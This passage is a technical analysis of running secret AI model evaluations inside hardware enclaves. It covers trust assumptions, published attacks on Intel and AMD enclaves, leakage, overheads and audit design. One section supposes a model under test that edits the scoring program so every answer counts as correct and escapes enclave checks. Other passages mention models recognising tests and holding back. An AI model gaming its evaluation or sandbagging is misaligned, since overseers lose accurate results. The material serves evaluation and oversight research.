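Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud operator and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, though they don't claim that it removes the need for trust. An attack would need access to the machine, which only the operator has, and the signing keys, which only the chip maker has. The chip maker would also find it hard to single out one victim, because the processor's closed-source software is the same for every customer.

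For a benchmark, this assumption seems fairly safe. Intel sells the same protection to many other customers and would risk that business by helping one of them get a better test score. A government evaluator has more reason to worry. Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so the US government could in principle pressure all three. Singapore's institute might want to consider this before using the method for a test that touches on national security.

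In the pilot, however, a dishonest Google could have deceived the evaluators without Intel's help, because they relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. In the general design, evaluators check the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificates themselves. AVERI was in much the same position as the woman in Bursell's example, who cannot take a man's word that he is running her program in an enclave.

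If Google had wanted to read AVERI's prompts, it could have run PySyft and Gemini on an ordinary virtual machine, with no memory encryption, and had its attestation service sign a report listing the measurements AVERI expected. AVERI would have seen that the measurements matched and encrypted its prompts with a key from that machine. Google could then have read the prompts in the machine's memory.

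Nothing suggests that Google did this. Several teams would have had to cooperate, including the one that runs the attestation service, and customers would have little reason to use that service again if they learned of a false report. These are reasons to trust Google, but the evaluators used an enclave to avoid having to trust it.

Google could inspect its own machine, so it didn't need an attestation to know what was running there. It mainly had to make sure that PySyft and AVERI's code would not copy its model's weights into the answers, and it could review both beforehand.

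Adding an independent verifier would have been the easier improvement. If AVERI or someone it trusted had checked Intel's signature directly, Google could not have passed off an ordinary machine as an enclave without breaking the hardware or obtaining Intel's keys. Google would still have controlled the building and the hypervisor (the software that manages a server's virtual machines), which makes several known attacks possible.

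With an independent host, Google would have lost that control too, but it would have needed the enclave to protect its weights from the host. Amazon and Microsoft are obvious candidates, but they compete with Google in AI. The roles were better separated in the 2024 test, where Microsoft ran the cloud and was neither the model owner nor the evaluator, but that test involved nothing secret.

Neither change would have solved the problem of the unread code. An honest verifier on a neutral machine would have correctly confirmed which software the enclave was running, but AVERI still would not have known what that software contained.

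AVERI also depended on Google for the operating system inside the enclave. Google publishes the source code of Confidential Space's operating system and the measurements users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But every build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without those keys can rebuild the system and get the same hash. If outsiders could rebuild it exactly, a single honest one could expose a substituted system.

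### The case for guarding against accidents

Trask and colleagues defend the arrangement as a guard against accidental leaks, which contracts and promises not to log prompts cannot fully rule out. Google DeepMind (2026) likewise presents the enclave as a way to keep outside tests from being used to optimise a model later. The enclave keeps readable prompts out of the systems that might store a copy. Google's control of the attestation matters little for accidental leaks, because forging an attestation would be a deliberate act.

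This is a good argument, and an accident was probably the more likely problem with a company that had volunteered for the test. But the unread code weakens the argument somewhat. Software that serves a commercial model often keeps logs to help engineers find faults, and someone has to remember to switch them off. If Google's code had sent a forgotten log to storage outside the enclave, the prompts could have leaked by accident.

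Trask and colleagues list the unread code, the builds that outsiders cannot reproduce, and Google's part in the attestation as problems for future work.

### Breaking the hardware

The argument so far depends on the chips working as advertised. But from 2024 to 2026, researchers repeatedly broke both Intel and AMD enclaves, often with cheap equipment.

BadRAM, an attack published in December 2024, defeated AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology that protected the virtual machine in the 2024 test. The attack made a memory module appear larger than it was. Its discoverers said they could fake attestations with equipment that cost under \$10, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* listed the company's third- and fourth-generation server processors as affected and rated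 the flaw as medium severity. AMD released firmware that detects the manipulation. The attestation now shows whether that check has run, so an evaluator can refuse to use a machine that hasn't run it.

Later physical attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers at KU Leuven helped develop one such attack, Battering RAM, in 2025. The university reports that the device cost less than 50 euros and required limited access to the server's motherboard. The attack worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV on machines with older DDR4 memory. According to SecurityWeek, both companies replied that their products are not designed to withstand attacks requiring physical access. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

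Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended this kind of attack to the DDR5 memory in newer servers. Their second-hand equipment cost less than \$1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around \$170,000. They extracted an Intel machine's attestation key and could then sign false attestations for a machine with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check by using an attestation from another computer while running the work unprotected on their own. A separate GPU check therefore helps little once the main processor's attestation has been compromised.

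*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel repeated its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest interposer attack, which is cheaper still. The parts cost \$159, not counting labour and development. Someone needs physical access to the machine once, for a few minutes, and can do everything else through software. The device blocks some new data from reaching memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The attack affects Intel's TDX and newer SGX systems as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers read the memory of a protected virtual machine and forged an attestation. They had warned Intel and AMD in advance. The Hacker News reported the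 attack (*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026) less than three weeks after Google announced its pilot, which had used TDX.

For most customers, the chip makers can reasonably exclude physical attacks. A bank that rents an enclave relies on the cloud company to lock the building and check who goes in, and the cloud company normally has no use for the bank's data. But when a party to a model test hosts the machine, locking the building doesn't protect the other party's secret from the host. In the pilot, the host was Google. With AIGovTool, the risk would be reversed, because the borrower keeps the machine on its own premises and could take as long as it liked to attack the enclave and get the custodian's weights.

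The host might not have to touch the machine used in the test. Someone who extracts a key from one Intel processor can use it to vouch for a different computer, so a dishonest host could prepare the attack on a spare server. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings, which some blockchain projects have begun to do. That would stop a hobbyist with a server at home, but it would not protect an evaluator from a dishonest host that owns the secure building.

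Attestation also provides little evidence of where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let a user check a genuine enclave and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Trask and colleagues' design ties the two by putting the enclave's public key in the attestation, so its developers would need to test it against such attacks.

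### Attacks without an interposer

A host can also attack some enclaves without an interposer, in some cases using only software. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, gave a malicious host full access to virtual machines under AMD's SEV-SNP and let it forge their attestations. Mior, which a team including some of the same researchers disclosed in November 2026, had similar effects. It requires control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up software, as well as a plug-in device such as a graphics card. It worked in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one processor. A third attack, Skyfall, let the host read data that a protected virtual machine had left in the processor.

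AMD usually fixes such flaws. According to SecurityWeek, it released patches for another attack, StackWarp, about six months before researchers published it in January 2026. But fixes take time to reach the machines. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD issued its first fixes for the two November attacks in August, while server makers had to wait until November and December for the remaining firmware. Trask and colleagues note that an evaluator can refuse a processor with outdated low-level software, because the software's version affects the key that signs the attestation.

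The Gemini pilot ran on Intel processors, so the AMD attacks did not apply to it. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant, because it showed that a host could work out what users had asked a language model inside an enclave built with Intel's TDX. The host does this without decrypting anything, by tracking which parts of memory the enclave uses while the tokeniser looks up the words of a prompt. Different words use different parts of memory. On average, the reconstructed prompts were 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, an open Google model. The GPU's protection does not prevent this, because the tokeniser normally runs on the main processor.

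The researchers worked with small virtual machines with a single virtual processor, and a busier machine might be harder to follow. But the attack targets what AVERI wanted to hide. As host, Google would have had the control over the machine that the attack requires, and as model owner it already knew how its tokeniser worked.

*TDXRay* (2026) reports that Intel and AMD both responded to the attack. Intel said that software inside the enclave can prevent it if developers follow Intel's guidelines. AMD said that the techniques were known and out of scope for its own products. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokeniser whose memory use doesn't depend on the words, and found the slowdown acceptable. In the pilot, whoever supplied the tokeniser, presumably Google, would have been responsible for making this change. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, so it may have been unable to check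 whether the tokeniser had such protection.

Several of the researchers who found TDXRay work at Google, and Google researchers also contributed to DDRop and Skyfall. Hornetz and colleagues notified Google about TDXRay in November 2025, nine months before the company announced the pilot. Google therefore knew how to protect AVERI's prompts from this attack, and how to carry it out. Trask and colleagues do not mention the attack.

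No participant in the demonstrations has reported an attack, and a large company would take a considerable risk by attacking its own evaluator. But an evaluator can't assume that breaking into an enclave would cost the host too much to be worthwhile.

### What the scores and the traffic reveal

Some information has to leave the enclave for the test to be useful, but a single score can reveal very little of a model's weights. On a test with 1,000 questions, the number of correct answers can take 1,001 values, or about 10 bits of information. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the Cambridge experiment, has roughly 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, so an evaluator who smuggled out 10 bits per run would need about 13 billion runs to copy it.

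The test is a much smaller secret, so the model owner can learn something useful about it from even a few scores. Suppose a model gets 70% of the 1,000 questions right. The owner then submits a version built to answer every chemistry question incorrectly, and the score drops to 63%, a loss of 70 correct answers. If the original model is about as good at chemistry as at everything else, roughly 100 of the questions are about chemistry. By repeating this with other subjects, the owner could find out what the test covers without reading the questions.

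An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of runs or by not giving the owner the score. PySyft lets the parties agree on both. The Cambridge design publishes every score, so there the evaluator would need to watch for an owner who submits many slightly different models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's account of the pilot, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run. It could therefore decide how much Google learned about them. The enclave cannot control what an evaluator tells the owner afterwards.

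A model's full answers reveal more about it than a score does. One risk, which Schnabl and colleagues leave unsolved, is that users of an audited model might extract parts of it with carefully chosen prompts. Ordinary customers pose the same risk, so an evaluator who gets only the same kind of answers as customers do adds little to it.

The host can also learn something from encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its timing, and usually not its approximate length. A refusal may take two sentences, while an answer to a dangerous question can fill a page. In the pilot, Google could have estimated how often Gemini complied by counting the long answers that left the enclave, unless the software disguised their length.

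Secret code inside the enclave could deliberately leak part of a prompt to the host by answering a little faster or slower depending on what the prompt contains. The list of permitted functions wouldn't prevent this, because every calculation takes time. The enclave could remove most of this leakage by padding all answers to the same length and releasing them together at a time fixed in advance. Trask and colleagues don't say whether the pilot did either.

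### Trust in each demonstration

The table lists the parties that others had to trust in each of the main demonstrations. All except the Gemini pilot used public models, so most entries describe the trust that the same setup would have required with real secrets. Every demonstration also depended on the software that controlled the enclave or recorded the measurements.

| Demonstration | Trust needed to protect the weights | Trust needed to protect the test | Trust needed to believe the result |
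|---|---|---|---|
| AIGovTool (2023) | Intel, and the borrower not to attack the hardware | No test took place. An evaluator would have to trust Intel and inspect the custodian's code | No score |
| AICert (2024) | Microsoft, which could have read the unencrypted memory | No test took place | Microsoft, for the record of the training |
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute (2024) | AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and Anthropic's own reviewers to notice harmful code | AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft | The researcher who received the unpublished score |
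| Attestable Audits (2025) | Amazon, as both chip designer and host | Amazon, and the regulator that agreed the test | Amazon for the calculation, and the evaluator and regulator for the quality of the test |
| PAL\*M (2026) | No outside host, if the owner runs the machine | The model owner, whose ordinary software could read the questions | Intel and NVIDIA, and the model owner not to attack the hardware |
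| AVERI's test in the Gemini pilot (2026) | Google's own reviewers, to notice code that copied weights into the answers | Google as host, attestation service and supplier of unread code; Intel and NVIDIA; and AVERI, which held MLCommons's prompts | AVERI's judges, and Google to load the model it named |

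## Can the method handle the largest models and more demanding tests?

The Gemini pilot fitted on a single NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB of memory, but the largest models are far too big for one GPU. If a model has $P$ weights of $b$ bytes each, and each GPU has $m$ bytes of memory, the weights alone need at least $Pb/m$ GPUs. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 GB, which requires at least 13 H100s, or 25 at two bytes each. The GPUs also need room for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the texts and the number processed at once.

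Newer GPUs have more memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report 183 GB of usable memory on a B200. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, report about 287 GB on a B300. Both chips belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, and both teams used eight-GPU servers. One such server could therefore hold a trillion weights at one byte each. However, FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* says the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes (thousands of GB), and concludes that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for running them.

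### What travels between the GPUs

When developers spread a model over several GPUs, each GPU often holds a slice of every layer. The GPUs calculate their parts of a layer's result, exchange them, and go on to the next layer. These partial results depend on both the secret prompt and the secret weights, so an eavesdropper might learn something about both. An enclave for a large model therefore has to protect data moving between the main processor and the GPUs, between the GPUs in a server, and between servers.

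Hopper does only part of this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Hopper's eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic to and from the main processor but not the traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could access this traffic, but adds that equipment to decode NVIDIA's proprietary connection may be hard to obtain. An evaluator shouldn't rely on that difficulty for long, since the TEE.fail researchers built their memory attack from cheap second-hand equipment.

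Blackwell encrypts NVLink too, for up to eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine. Yin and Wang ran pairs of B300s this way and measured 510 GB/s between the two GPUs. The host runs the software that manages the NVLink switches, and they found that the attestation covers neither that software nor the routes it sets up. The encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but users have to trust the host about how their GPUs are connected.

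It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements over the H100, while Yin and Wang describe hardware that blocks outsiders from reading the memory but does not encrypt it.

Connecting several servers is harder because NVIDIA's confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they normally do, so data have to go through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid measured only about 10 GB/s on the encrypted path between a GPU and the main processor, and they did not try a model spread over several servers. A new standard, TDISP, could bring GPUs and network cards directly into the enclave, but it needs hardware and drivers that their system did not yet have. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many servers as the next step for their method.

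A larger machine would avoid the network. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one rack. According to AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, it has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, enough for weights of several terabytes. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes it as the first rack with confidential computing across the whole system, including every connection between its chips. NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production. If it works as described, it removes the memory limit for many of the largest models, but none of the evaluation projects has used one.

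### How much speed an enclave costs

Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5%, but measurements published in 2026 range from almost nothing to 39%.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* is the closest match to the pilot and used the same type of rented Google machine. Protection reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them as percentages of the slower, protected speed.

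The average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%. These figures are probably a poor guide to the delay on a machine with spare capacity, because most of the wait was probably time in a queue. The researchers sent ten requests a second to Mistral and five to Qwen, but in their other experiment the unprotected machine completed at most about 1.5 and 1.0 a second. They did not look for the cause of the slowdown. They had also switched off Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine starts with.

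The Blackwell studies come from companies with a commercial interest in enclaves. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala. NVIDIA published its own results in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. All the losses below are relative to the same work without protection.

| Study | GPUs | Model and conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
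| | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models | 13–27% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% |

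The GPU's own calculations hardly slow down. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes mainly from communication, especially between the main processor and the GPU.

To produce a token, the main processor sends the GPU a long series of instructions. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per instruction without protection and 15.7 with it, because the enclave encrypts the channel. A 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, needed about 185 instructions per step. The expected delay is

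$$185 \times (15.7 - 3.45)\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.27\ \text{ms},$$

and the measured step lengthened by 2.28 ms, from 4.51 to 6.79. Software can avoid most of this by recording the series once and replaying it with a single instruction. In a synthetic test, replaying the whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The 34–39% loss has a related cause. The main processor fetches each new token from the GPU, and standard software does this while the GPU works on the next one. In an enclave, the software has to wait for the encrypted copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread. Together with replayed instructions, this cut the loss on a single GPU to around 1%. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one experiment by switching off a setting that normally makes vLLM faster. Their B300 figures mostly come from single runs, so small differences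 between the figures mean little.

Encrypting NVLink, the connection between GPUs, also slows evaluations that use several GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, it reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10–18%. This matters most while the model processes the prompt, because the GPUs then exchange a lot of data at once. A long answer spreads that delay over more tokens, so multiple-choice tests with one-letter answers are among the worst cases in relative terms, although they still finish quickly.

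The 5% figure is reasonable for well-adapted software and long answers, but not as a general estimate. Trask and colleagues did not measure the pilot, and Google's software may have been better or worse adapted than the programs in these studies.

An evaluator can probably tolerate the higher figures. A throughput loss of $f$ multiplies the running time by $1/(1-f)$, so a 20% loss makes a ten-hour test take twelve and a half hours. This is a small slowdown compared with the 110-fold slowdown of the Cambridge team's processor-only enclave. The loss would matter much more to a company that served all its customers from enclaves, since it would need a quarter more GPUs for the same work.

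Loading the model is slower too. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped three models in and out of one H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, mainly because the models loaded faster. An evaluator, however, normally loads a model only once. Yin and Wang also reduced the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by using several encrypted channels in parallel.

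### Fixed questions and automatic graders

The demonstrations of mutual secrecy all used fixed prompts, which suit an enclave. Both sides can agree beforehand on everything that will run, the model needs no outside connection, and little output has to leave the enclave. But outside testing now goes beyond fixed prompts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the secure testing infrastructure implemented so far falls short of what is possible. For the more demanding tests, it helps to distinguish a lack of tools from a conflict between the test itself and secrecy.

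Automatic grading requires the smallest change to the method. The Cambridge audit already scored answers automatically, but a modern grader is often a large language model, which would need its own memory and its own entry in the attestation. Bicakci's design for grant applications already puts a grading model in an enclave and signs its output. *Auditor in a box*, a forum post, proposes replacing a human intermediary with a trusted language model in a sealed environment. There is no fundamental obstacle to combining such a grader with a secret model and a secret test, though no published evaluation has done so.

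The grader has to run inside the enclave, because the owner of a commercial grading service could read any answers sent to it and possibly infer the questions. To catch the grader's mistakes, an evaluator could have the enclave release a random sample of graded answers for people to check.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Some evaluators want to see what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need this access because models may recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. With access, they can look for signs of this recognition in the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer), or alter the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

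*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the one existing demonstration, in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, read the activations of GLM-5.1 in an enclave. The model has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight H200s, Hopper GPUs with more memory than the H100. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and an enclave service from Tinfoil, which also published the account.

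The post gives the enclave's overhead as 33–38%, though its table appears to put GLM-5.1 at 33.4% and an unnamed model at 38.3%. The tool copies out activations with small pieces of Python code after each layer. Replayed instructions skip that code, so vLLM must return to sending every instruction separately, each with its own encryption overhead. For the unnamed model, the tool lengthened the run from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds without an enclave, and the enclave lengthened it further to 2.168 seconds, so the tool added nearly twice as much time as the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest sending separate instructions only for the layers an evaluator wants to read.

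This is good evidence that the method can handle a large model, but weaker evidence about secrecy, because anyone can download GLM-5.1 and Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted.

With a proprietary model, the owner would worry about what the activations reveal. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, by a $d \times d$ matrix of weights, $W$, to give $y = Wx$. An evaluator who records $d$ independent inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$, and the matching outputs as the columns of $Y$, can calculate

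$$W = YX^{-1}.$$

If $d$ is 8,000, copying the matrix takes only 8,000 tokens of text, about as much as a long article. Rounding would make the copy slightly inexact. These recordings contain twice as many numbers as the matrix, so a strict limit on the output would prevent this particular theft.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 ICML conference paper, proposes an interface that gives evaluators useful measurements without exposing the model's weights, and that controls everything leaving the enclave. For example, an evaluator might receive only the verdict of a small program that checks the model's activations for signs of deception. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for production, but somebody still has to build and test this interface.

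### Tests that retrain the model

An evaluator may want to fine-tune a model to see how easily someone could remove its refusals, or to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. AICert recorded a fine-tuning run in 2024 but did not encrypt the memory. PAL\*M can sign a record of fine-tuning in an enclave. No published test has let an outside evaluator fine-tune a secret model with secret data.

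The enclave adds a modest amount of running time. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200 GPUs, and each step took 15.8 seconds inside the enclave, 13% longer than the 13.95 seconds it took outside. The difference grew to 24% when the weights were stored in a more compact format. Encrypting the traffic between the GPUs accounted for all of the difference.

Memory is the larger problem. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes per weight, so a trillion weights would need 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100s. Evaluators can avoid most of this memory use by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

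Both sides would also need to agree on what happens to the retrained model. Its weights contain the owner's model and traces of the evaluator's data, so neither side can safely take them. The enclave could test the retrained model, release the scores and delete the rest. This would only require writing and approving the code.

### Agents with tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by running code or browsing websites. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the institute runs an agent's actions in a sandbox to limit the agent's access to other systems. None of the demonstrations of mutual secrecy included such a sandbox.

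The evaluator could run the sandbox on its own computers and connect it to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The owner still would not see the agent's actions, and the sandbox would have no access to the weights. If the sandbox must run in the owner's cloud, it could run in a separate enclave. A test that simulates a company's network might need dozens of protected machines, but this too is a problem of engineering and cost.

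When an agent uses the open internet, an enclave can encrypt its requests on their way to a website, but the website has to read them to answer them. No improvement in enclaves could change that. If Gemini used Google Search during a secret test, Google could read the search terms and might work out what the test was about. Evaluators can give the agent a saved copy of the relevant websites instead, but then they can't test how it handles the live internet.

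Agents can also learn a lot about their surroundings. AISI let the agent OpenClaw explore a sandbox whose only outside network access was to language models. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, and worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and the timeline of its research. Some of the clues were in network settings and security certificates. An enclave would not have hidden these from an agent running inside it. A model that recognises its evaluator might behave differently, and one with internet access could pass on what it had found.

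### Transcripts that people must read

An agent can work for hours and leave a record of hundreds of pages. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow such a record and decide which parts to investigate. Evaluators need to see the text to do this, so a single score from the enclave isn't enough.

The Gemini pilot showed that an enclave can send encrypted answers to an evaluator for people to read, and the same would work for longer texts. But longer texts could let hidden code leak more of the model's weights. A transcript of a million tokens, at about four characters each, takes up 4 MB, so a thousand transcripts take up 4 GB. At one byte per weight, that is less than half a percent of a trillion-parameter model but half of an 8-billion-parameter one. The transcripts may also contain the model's reasoning, which owners often keep private.

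The alternative is to let people read and search the transcripts inside the enclave and take out only their conclusions. This fits poorly with attestation, which lets both sides approve a fixed program in advance, because a person's future actions can't be hashed as a program can. *INTCC* (2026) proposes treating the person as untrusted and checking each action against agreed rules as they work. The system is designed for confidential computing in general, and a version for evaluations would still need rules for judging whether a search or an excerpt reveals too much.

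### Safeguards outside the model

Customers rarely use a model on its own. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert distinguish the model from the system around it, which includes safety filters and the setting in which people use it. To find out whether criminals could misuse a product, an evaluator has to test the whole system.

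Filters are programs, often small models, so an owner could load them into the enclave with the main model. This needs more memory and another round of code approval, but no new technology.

Other safeguards work only if the owner can see what users do. The owner may compare an account's requests over several weeks, have staff read suspicious conversations, and then block the account. An evaluator can't find out whether the staff would notice an attack while hiding the attack from them. Automatic monitoring could move into the enclave, but the evaluator would have to test human review separately, with prompts it is willing to reveal to the owner.

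### Would an enclave stop a model that changes its own test?

Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could also be used to test models that are good at hacking. They write that if such a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or the software running the test, the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt at once. They present this as speculation, and the pilot did not test it.

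In ordinary attestation, Bicakci explains, the measurement is a hash of the enclave's initial code and configuration. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. A model that gained administrator access could therefore change the code afterwards. Trask and colleagues point out the same risk for remote logins.

Suppose an enclave starts, and the evaluator checks its attestation and sends the questions. The model then finds a flaw in the test software and edits the scoring program in memory so that every answer counts as correct. The register still contains the hash from startup, because no software has added a new measurement. A second attestation would therefore show the expected value with a genuine signature, and the enclave would issue the false score with that attestation.

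Even a mismatch would not shut the machine down by itself. It gives the other party a reason to withhold its data, but in this example the enclave already has that data. Somebody would have to write software that keeps checking and shuts the machine down when a check fails. That software would also need protection from the model, since a model that controls the operating system could disable it.

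Developers could improve protection by running the agent's tools, the scoring program and the weights in separate enclaves, so that breaking out of the sandbox would not give the model access to the rest. They could also make the program files read-only and hash the weights again after the test, which would take about half an hour for 1,000 GB at PAL\*M's speed. The second hash would reveal lasting changes to the weights, but not a change that the model had reversed before the check.

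A rule that halts the machine after any change would be useless for agents, because they are supposed to write files and run programs. The developers would have to specify which changes are allowed. The runtime checks in *INTCC* are closer than ordinary attestation to what Trask and colleagues have in mind, but nobody has demonstrated them against a model trying to get around them.

An enclave can make such a model harder to supervise. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that enclaves disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, so outsiders can't use them to monitor or alter what the software does. That protects the weights and the questions, but it stops the host's security staff from looking into the machine when an agent misbehaves. The evaluator would have to build monitoring into the approved code, or run the agent's tools on a separate machine where it can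 record every action and cut the connection.

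## What would a working audit regime need beyond these demonstrations?

An audit regime is a standing arrangement under which outsiders regularly test developers' models. It needs someone to choose which model to test and when, and someone to act on a bad result. An enclave would only produce the results, even if it could run any test on any model. In the demonstrations, volunteers settled these other matters by agreement.

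### What a signed score can settle

Large developers publish safety frameworks with danger thresholds. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that completes half the tasks in a hacking test. An enclave suits this kind of promise because it can sign a score of, say, 62% together with the hashes of the model and the test, so the company can't credibly report a lower figure later. If the signed record goes into a public log, its date shows whether the test came before the release.

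But the company chose the file, and it may have submitted an early version or an unusually cautious one. It may also have used the model internally for months, in which case a test shortly before release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Other risks depend on facts about the company's procedures that an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of it and what staff do when they see worrying behaviour.

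A sealed test is also better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a low score may understate what the model can do. A model that completes 62% of the tasks can evidently do them, but one that completes 30% might manage more with better tools, or, as Apollo Research warns, it might have recognised the test and held back.

Some thresholds have no test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. To judge this, METR used a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other unpublished data. No set of secret questions could have replaced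 those data, because how much a model speeds up research depends on what the staff use it for and how fast the company was moving before.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

The most concrete promise here is Anthropic's commitment, quoted in *AViD Workshop 2026*, to a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to specific weights. FlashProve is such a prototype, but its developers tested it on a Meta model, and Anthropic does not yet give customers proofs with Claude's answers.

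FlashProve's commitment to the weights is a 6.5 MB file. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, making one takes about 39 minutes per model, and it then covers roughly 16 million requests. In an audit, the enclave that runs the test could also compute the commitment from the weights it has loaded and sign it together with the score. Customers or regulators could then check later answers against that commitment. The enclave has to compute the commitment itself, because otherwise the model's owner could commit to different weights from the ones it submitted.

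Proving every answer would cost far too much, but a regulator could ask for proofs at random. Suppose the owner secretly answers a share $s$ of requests with a cheaper model, which picks a different next token with probability $d$. The regulator collects answers as an ordinary customer and then demands proofs for $n$ randomly chosen tokens. The owner passes every check with probability

$$(1 - sd)^n.$$

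If $s$ and $d$ are both 10%, the regulator needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of catching the owner. For requests of 1,024 tokens, Pogorelec reports that each proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. The regulator would therefore download 5.6 GB and spend about 85 minutes checking, which is quite manageable.

The calculation assumes that an honest owner passes every check, which would require the owner to serve the whole-number copy of the model that FlashProve can prove and always pick the most likely token. Commercial services often pick tokens with some randomness. FlashProve's copy of Llama also disagreed with the ordinary version on several percent of tokens, so an honest owner who served the ordinary version would fail far more checks than the cheat in the example, who fails 1%.

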